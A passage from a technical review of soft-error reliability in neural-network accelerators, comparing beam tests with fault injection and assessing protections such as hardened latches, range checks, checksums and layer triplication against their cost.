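Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested two Nvidia GPUs, the K40 and the newer V100. They published only relative rates, to protect business-sensitive information, so readers cannot compare their results with a budget in FIT. Crashes were more common than silent corruption in every network they tested. On the Coral TPU, silent corruption was more common than crashes. Coelho and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the computer that controls the accelerator and runs its drivers is separate from it and was outside the beam.

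Switching on error correction in the K40's memories reduced silent corruption by only 14–22%, depending on the network. Many of the errors it removed would not have changed the answer. For the detector YOLOv1, the share of silent corruptions that were critical rose from 8% to 61%.

Taken literally, these figures mean that critical errors became about six times as frequent with error correction on, because the critical share rose while the total error rate fell by only 21%. Removing harmless errors can't explain this increase, since it raises the critical share without adding critical errors. The two shares may come from small numbers of events, so the safest conclusion is that error correction did not clearly reduce critical errors.

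### Do beams and simulations agree?

On GPUs, flipping one bit per run in software makes errors look less serious than they are in beam tests. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected four kinds of fault into the output of GPU instructions while the detector YOLOv3 ran: a single bit flip, a random number in place of one result, random numbers across a whole warp (a group of 32 threads that run together), and zeros across a whole warp. The combined share of critical errors from all four was close to the share in beam tests. It was 3.53 times the share from single bit flips alone in 16-bit floating point and 8.66 times in 32-bit.

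That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They injected faults on images where the beam had already caused critical errors, and those images may be unusually sensitive. They also combined the four kinds of fault without measuring how often neutrons cause each kind. Still, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* reports errors that affect whole groups of threads in a detailed circuit model of a GPU, where faults in the gates produced wrong results at regular intervals that line up with the warps.

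Beam tests of the Coral TPU indicate less vulnerability than simulation does. In the beam tests, 0.11% of the errors that reached the output changed the class. In Tonetto and colleagues' register-level simulations of an 8×8 array, 0.34% of all injected faults changed ResNet-50's class. The simulated figure should be the lower of the two, because its denominator includes faults that never reached the output. The chips differ, and the beam figure is based on a few events, but the comparison gives no sign that simulations of systolic arrays understate class changes as single-bit injection on GPUs does.

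Hari, Rech and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model*, combined the two methods instead of choosing between them. They exposed GPUs to a beam while running small programs that repeat a single type of instruction, to measure how often neutrons corrupt its result and in what pattern. They then injected the same patterns into complete programs in software to see how often they reached the output. The estimate is

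$$\text{FIT}=s\sum_{n} f_n\sum_{m} r_{n,m}\,p_{n,m}$$

where f is the share of the program's instructions that are of type n, r is the measured rate of error pattern m in that type, p is the probability that this pattern corrupts the program's output, and s adjusts for how fast the program issues instructions. The beam supplies r, so the method needs no assumed raw rate, and a new program needs no new beam time.

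Hari and colleagues found that either step alone overestimates silent corruption and can rank programs differently. The beam step counts every wrong instruction result as a wrong answer, and the injection step leaves out how rarely some instructions go wrong. They measured seven common instruction types, which made up nearly half of the instructions in their test programs.

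## How are vulnerability figures used to decide what to protect?

Running every calculation three times and taking a majority vote would stop most silent corruption, but it triples the hardware or the running time. Designers therefore protect only part of a chip or network, and use vulnerability figures to choose which part. The best choice is the part where protection prevents the most failures per unit of added area or time, which isn't always the most vulnerable part.

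In an earlier example, one layer took 90% of the cycles and had an AVF of 1%, while another took 10% and had an AVF of 11%. If voting corrects every fault, running the short layer three times adds 20% to the running time and removes the 1.1 percentage points it contributes to the network's 2.0% AVF. Running the long layer three times adds 180% and removes the 0.9 points it contributes.

### Hardening the most sensitive latches

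A hardened latch has extra circuitry that makes a particle strike less likely to flip its bit. Li and colleagues considered three designs in their 2017 study.

| Latch design | Area | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| Strike suppression | 1.15 | 6.3 times lower |
| Redundant node | 2 | 37 times lower |
| Triplicated | 3.5 | A million times lower |

Since flips in a few high bits cause most class changes, one study used the most fault-resistant latch designs for those bits and smaller designs elsewhere. For AlexNet, this cut the failure rate of the datapath latches 100-fold and increased latch area by about 20% in 16-bit floating point and 25% in a 16-bit fixed-point format.

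These figures imply that very few latches cause nearly all the failures. The two stronger designs at least double a latch's area, so a 20% area budget allows them in at most a fifth of the latches. The failure rate of the remaining latches can fall by a factor of 6.3 at most, so those latches must have caused no more than about 6% of the failures originally.

The 100-fold reduction also applies only to the latches. When Eyeriss runs AlexNet in the fixed-point format, its unprotected buffers fail so much more often than its datapath that hardening the latches would lower the total failure rate by less than 0.1%.

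### Checking that values stay in their normal range

Most errors that change the predicted class produce unusually large activations, which software can check for. Li and colleagues ran each network without faults, recorded the smallest and largest activation in every layer, and widened that range by 10% to avoid false alarms. During inference, the host processor checks each layer's output in the shared buffer against this range while the array computes the next layer.

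In tests with 180,000 single-bit faults in AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN, the check caught 92.5% of the faults that caused silent corruption (its recall). The paper's introduction gives 92.08% for selected networks and formats. The check cut Eyeriss's calculated failure rate from 8.55 to 0.35 FIT in 32-bit floating point, but only from 2.63 to 0.79 FIT in 16-bit.

The reported precision of 90.21% (97.84% for the selected cases) is one minus the share of all injected faults that were harmless but still set off the alarm, whereas precision normally means the share of alarms that are justified. Suppose 1% of faults would change the class. Out of 1,000 faults, the check would catch about nine of the ten harmful ones and flag about 98 harmless ones, so only one alarm in 12 would be justified. These unnecessary alarms matter little, because faults are rare and an unnecessary rerun does no harm. Alarms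 on fault-free runs would matter more, and neither percentage measures them.

The test excluded ConvNet and the two narrow-range fixed-point formats because faults there rarely produce extreme values. The study used one of those formats, a 16-bit type, for Eyeriss's buffers, so the check may work less well on the accelerator it was meant for.

Other techniques limit extreme activations instead of raising an alarm. This corrects some errors immediately, but it can also change correct values. In Esposito and colleagues' tests, the Swap ReLU6 technique lowered ResNet-18's fault-free accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.14% to 72.80%. Adaptive Clipper lowered it to 84.13%, and Ranger left it unchanged. When bits in a GPU's registers were permanently stuck, the unprotected network was 87.08% accurate, while the three protected versions were between 71.75% and 81.62% accurate. Since most runs have no fault,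 a 15-point drop in fault-free accuracy would cause far more wrong outputs than the faults do.

### Checksums on matrix products

A checksum can detect a fault in a matrix multiplication because the outputs for one position add up to the same number as the activations multiplied by the weights summed across channels. Suppose the activations are 3 and 2, channel 1 has weights 5 and −1, and channel 2 has weights 4 and 6. The outputs are 13 and 24, which add up to 37. The summed weights are 9 and 5, and 3 × 9 + 2 × 5 is also 37. If a flip raises the first output from 13 to 77, the outputs add up to 101 instead of 37, and the checksum detects the fault.

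One extra channel can check many others, so the overhead falls as the checksum covers more channels. But the checksum misses faults that change both sides of the comparison equally. This happens if a weight is already wrong when the chip adds up the weights. It also happens if a bit flips in an activation at the left edge of an output-stationary array whose last column computes the checksum, because every column then uses the same wrong value.

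With integers, any checksum mismatch means a fault. *TR-ABFT* (Hua, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents checksums for 8-bit arrays in spacecraft. The array's ordinary processing elements do the checking, so the method needs no new hardware. A sum of 16 weights doesn't fit in an 8-bit register, so one version splits the sum into parts and another keeps only its remainder after division by 239.

When two bits flip, their effects on the remainder can cancel, depending on the divisor. With a divisor of 255, one flip that raises an output by 1 and another that lowers it by 256 would leave the remainder unchanged, so the check would miss both. With 239, no two flips in a 32-bit sum can cancel this way. On a 16×16 array, the method added between 6.37% and 24.61% to the computation for ResNet, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. The lower figure is close to the minimum for that array, since one check channel for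 every 16 would add 6.25%. The method detects faults but does not correct them, so the chip has to repeat the tile.

Designers can also build the check into the array. *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (2026) describes an output-stationary array with extra PEs that compare the sums as data passes through.

Floating-point checksums are harder because rounding makes the two sums differ even on healthy hardware. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured these differences on a GPU for 4,096×4,096 matrices in bfloat16 and set a threshold that should give one false alarm per million products. The check caught 304 of 400 flips of a single exponent bit (76%), below the 90% target Khosla had set in advance. It caught 155 of 200 sign flips and none of 600 flips in the lowest mantissa bits.

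The size of the matrices explains much of this. For the random matrices in the test, the threshold corresponds to an error of about 13 in one output, and a typical output has a magnitude of around 21. A sign flip changes an output by twice its value, so the check should miss it when the output's magnitude is below about 6.6, which happens roughly a quarter of the time. Flipping a low mantissa bit changes an output by at most 3%, far too little for the check to detect. Khosla flipped bits only in the finished product, not in the weights or activations, so the 76% is not a detection rate for particle strikes.

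Some designers ignore small checksum mismatches because a network usually masks small errors. *ApproxABFT* (2023) does this for vision transformers, and according to *Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026) it has 43.39% less overhead than ordinary checksums. For language models, Huang, Di and Li added checksums only to the most sensitive layers and recovered most of the accuracy lost to faults, using a fraction of the extra arithmetic operations needed to protect every layer. They did not count memory access, although they point out that it is the main bottleneck and that checksums add to it.

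### Two or three copies of a layer

FORTALESA, the accelerator that Cherezova and colleagues designed, can switch protection on and off for each layer. In its unprotected mode, every processing element (PE) computes a different output. In the paired mode, two neighbouring PEs compute the same output, and one of them compares the partial sums. Each PE passes its data past its partner to the next PE of the same kind, so a flipped weight or activation can't reach both copies.

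Comparing two copies of a sum can reveal an error but not which copy is right. The chip therefore either averages the copies or sets every bit that differs to zero. Suppose the correct sum is 13 and a flip of bit 6 turns one copy into 77. Averaging gives 45, which halves the error, while zeroing restores 13. If bit 3 flips from 1 to 0 instead, the copies are 13 and 5. Averaging gives 9, but zeroing gives 5, which leaves the full error. Averaging also does little against flips in the highest bits, because half of such a large error still pushes the output to the top of its range.

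In the tripled mode, three PEs compute each output and the chip takes the majority value. One version has the voter in one of the three PEs, and another uses a fourth PE only for voting. The table shows results from the published formulas for a 48×48 array and a layer with a 32×32 output grid and 576 MACs per output.

| Mode | Effective array | Cycles, 64 channels | Cycles, 192 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
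| Unprotected | 48×48 | 1 | 1 |
| Paired | 48×24 | 1.45 times as many | 1.93 times |
| Tripled, groups of three | 32×24 | 2.05 times | 2.74 times |
| Tripled, groups of four | 24×24 | 2.73 times | 3.63 times |

The 64-channel layer slows down less because it leaves part of the unprotected array idle.

The added hardware also makes the array larger and can slow it even when the protection is off. The versions that zero the differing bits need about 12% more area than an ordinary array, and the one with groups of three runs at 357 MHz instead of 402 MHz, so an unprotected layer takes 13% longer. With averaging and groups of three, the area grows by 23% and the clock drops to 303 MHz, so an unprotected layer takes 33% longer.

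Each of AlexNet's five convolutional layers can run in one of three modes, which gives 243 combinations. Cherezova and colleagues plotted the AVF of each combination against its running time and marked those that no other combination beats on both. These form a trade-off curve, called a Pareto front, that runs from all layers unprotected, which is fastest, to all layers tripled, which is safest. A designer with a time limit picks the safest combination that meets it.

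The paired mode cut the AVF of some layers almost in half. For the tripled mode, the researchers assumed that the vote corrects every fault and injected none. The safe end of the curve therefore rests on an assumption that leaves out faults in the voter and in the signal that selects the mode.

FORTALESA reportedly needs one-sixth of the resources of permanently tripled hardware. This figure appears to refer to power multiplied by area, which rises about ninefold when both triple, so the saving in area alone is much smaller.

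### Protecting the blocks of a commercial chip

Tyagi and colleagues ranked the six main blocks of the Ethos-U55 by how much silent corruption each contributed, and the ranking did not follow size. The most vulnerable block, the traversal unit that steps through the inputs, has almost the same area as the activation unit, which was far less vulnerable. The chip only occasionally uses the block that moves data to and from external memory, so that block contributed about as much corruption as the weight decoder, which is half its size.

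They then calculated how much area the chip would need to meet their limit for ASIL D. Each block could have ordinary flip-flops, one of two hardened types, or a duplicate whose output the chip compares with the original's.

| Protection | Added area | Meets the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all blocks duplicated | About 100% | Yes |
| Quatro flip-flops in all blocks | About 60% | Narrowly misses |
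| TSPC-DICE flip-flops | Not stated | Misses by more |
| Best mixture | 53% | Yes |

Quatro cuts the flip rate by 98% but still captures voltage glitches from the logic. TSPC-DICE blocks these glitches but cuts direct flips by only 75%. The paper's list of techniques labels 0.98 and 0.75 as the share of flips that remains, but they must be reductions, because otherwise Quatro would prevent fewer direct flips than TSPC-DICE.

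Every mixture that met the limit included duplicates of the traversal unit and the weight decoder. The largest version of the chip needed duplicates of five of its six blocks. Adding 15% more area brought the rate down to about three times the limit, and meeting the limit took another 30%. These steps add up to 45%, but the results section gives 53% and the abstract gives 38%, so the exact increase is uncertain. Less protection might be enough if the assumed running time of 0.3 milliseconds is too short.

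### Deciding where and when to protect

A ranking can also guide how a network is deployed on existing hardware. In *RAPID-DNN*, Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026) divided the layers of five image classifiers between two accelerators. They flipped bits in one layer at a time, ranked the layers by lost accuracy, and searched for a division that balanced accuracy under faults with running time and energy. Average accuracy was 57.30%, compared with 47.49% for a division that ignored faults, while running time rose by 2.38% and energy use by 3.34%.

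The 9.81-point gain comes from a test in which each number had a 10% chance of a flipped bit, which is very different from a single particle strike. With a 1% chance, the gain was between 0.48 and 1.26 points. Ranking the layers by sensitivity contributed only 2.27 of the 9.81 points, and a search that treated all layers as equally sensitive achieved the rest. The overhead also varies widely around its average, with SqueezeNet taking 14.8% more time. A bigger problem is that the published procedure flips bits the same way on both accelerators, which gives no reason why moving a layer from one to the other would make it safer.

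*ProWAFT* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) chooses what to protect while the chip is running. Its FPGA has six regions, and the controller switches a region to tripled logic when the fault risk is high or the next layer is sensitive. Across 500 tasks, 78.0% succeeded without protection. Constant tripling raised this to 100% but cut throughput to 0.61 of the original, while switching achieved 98.8% success at 0.89 of the original throughput. The faults were in the FPGA's configuration memory, so the unprotected failure rate is a poor guide to the effect of flips in data registers.

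### When the ranking is wrong

All of these methods can protect the wrong layers if the vulnerability ranking comes from unrealistic faults. Debnath and colleagues corrupted 1% of the numbers in a layer and found AlexNet's second and first convolutional layers the most sensitive, with average losses of 58 and 36 percentage points of accuracy. But in Li and colleagues' single-fault tests, faults in AlexNet's early layers were the least likely to change the predicted class. A designer who triplicated the first two layers because of Debnath and colleagues' ranking might therefore protect the layers that need it least.

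For VGG-16, the same ranking puts the last fully connected layer first. On a 48×48 output-stationary array, that layer takes about 0.8% of the cycles and uses one of the 48 rows, so only about one strike in 6,000 would hit that row while the layer runs. Protecting the layer would make sense if its weights could be corrupted in memory, but it would do almost nothing against strikes on the array.

Software injection can also miss the block that most needs protection. The Ethos-U55's traversal unit holds no weights or activations, so flipping bits in tensors would not show a need to duplicate it. Even a register-level ranking of blocks depends on the network being run. In Tyagi and colleagues' tests, the memory-transfer block was more vulnerable than the activation unit with ResNet-18, but not necessarily with CifarNet.

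### What a reduction factor has to include

A claim that a technique makes a chip "100 times safer" needs three more facts: which faults it covers, how much area it adds, and how much longer the network takes to run. If a share c of all failures comes from the parts that the technique protects, and it cuts those failures by a factor R, the overall reduction is

$$\frac{1}{(1-c)+c/R}$$

With c at 90% and R at 100, the chip fails only about nine times less often. Even if R were a million, that factor would stay below ten.

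Protection that adds circuitry or lengthens the run also increases the number of particle strikes per image. If it lowers the AVF tenfold but adds 50% more exposed bits and doubles the running time, failures per image fall by a factor of 10 ÷ (1.5 × 2), or about 3.3. Duplicated blocks receive twice as many strikes. Comparing the two copies catches most of them, but each one it catches requires a rerun, and a car's control system has to leave time for that rerun before its deadline.

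AVF can overstate the benefit of protection even when the design is well chosen. In the two-layer example, tripling the short layer lowers the network's AVF from 2.0% to 0.75%, a cut of 63%. But each run also takes 20% longer and is hit by 20% more faults, so failures per image fall by only 55%.
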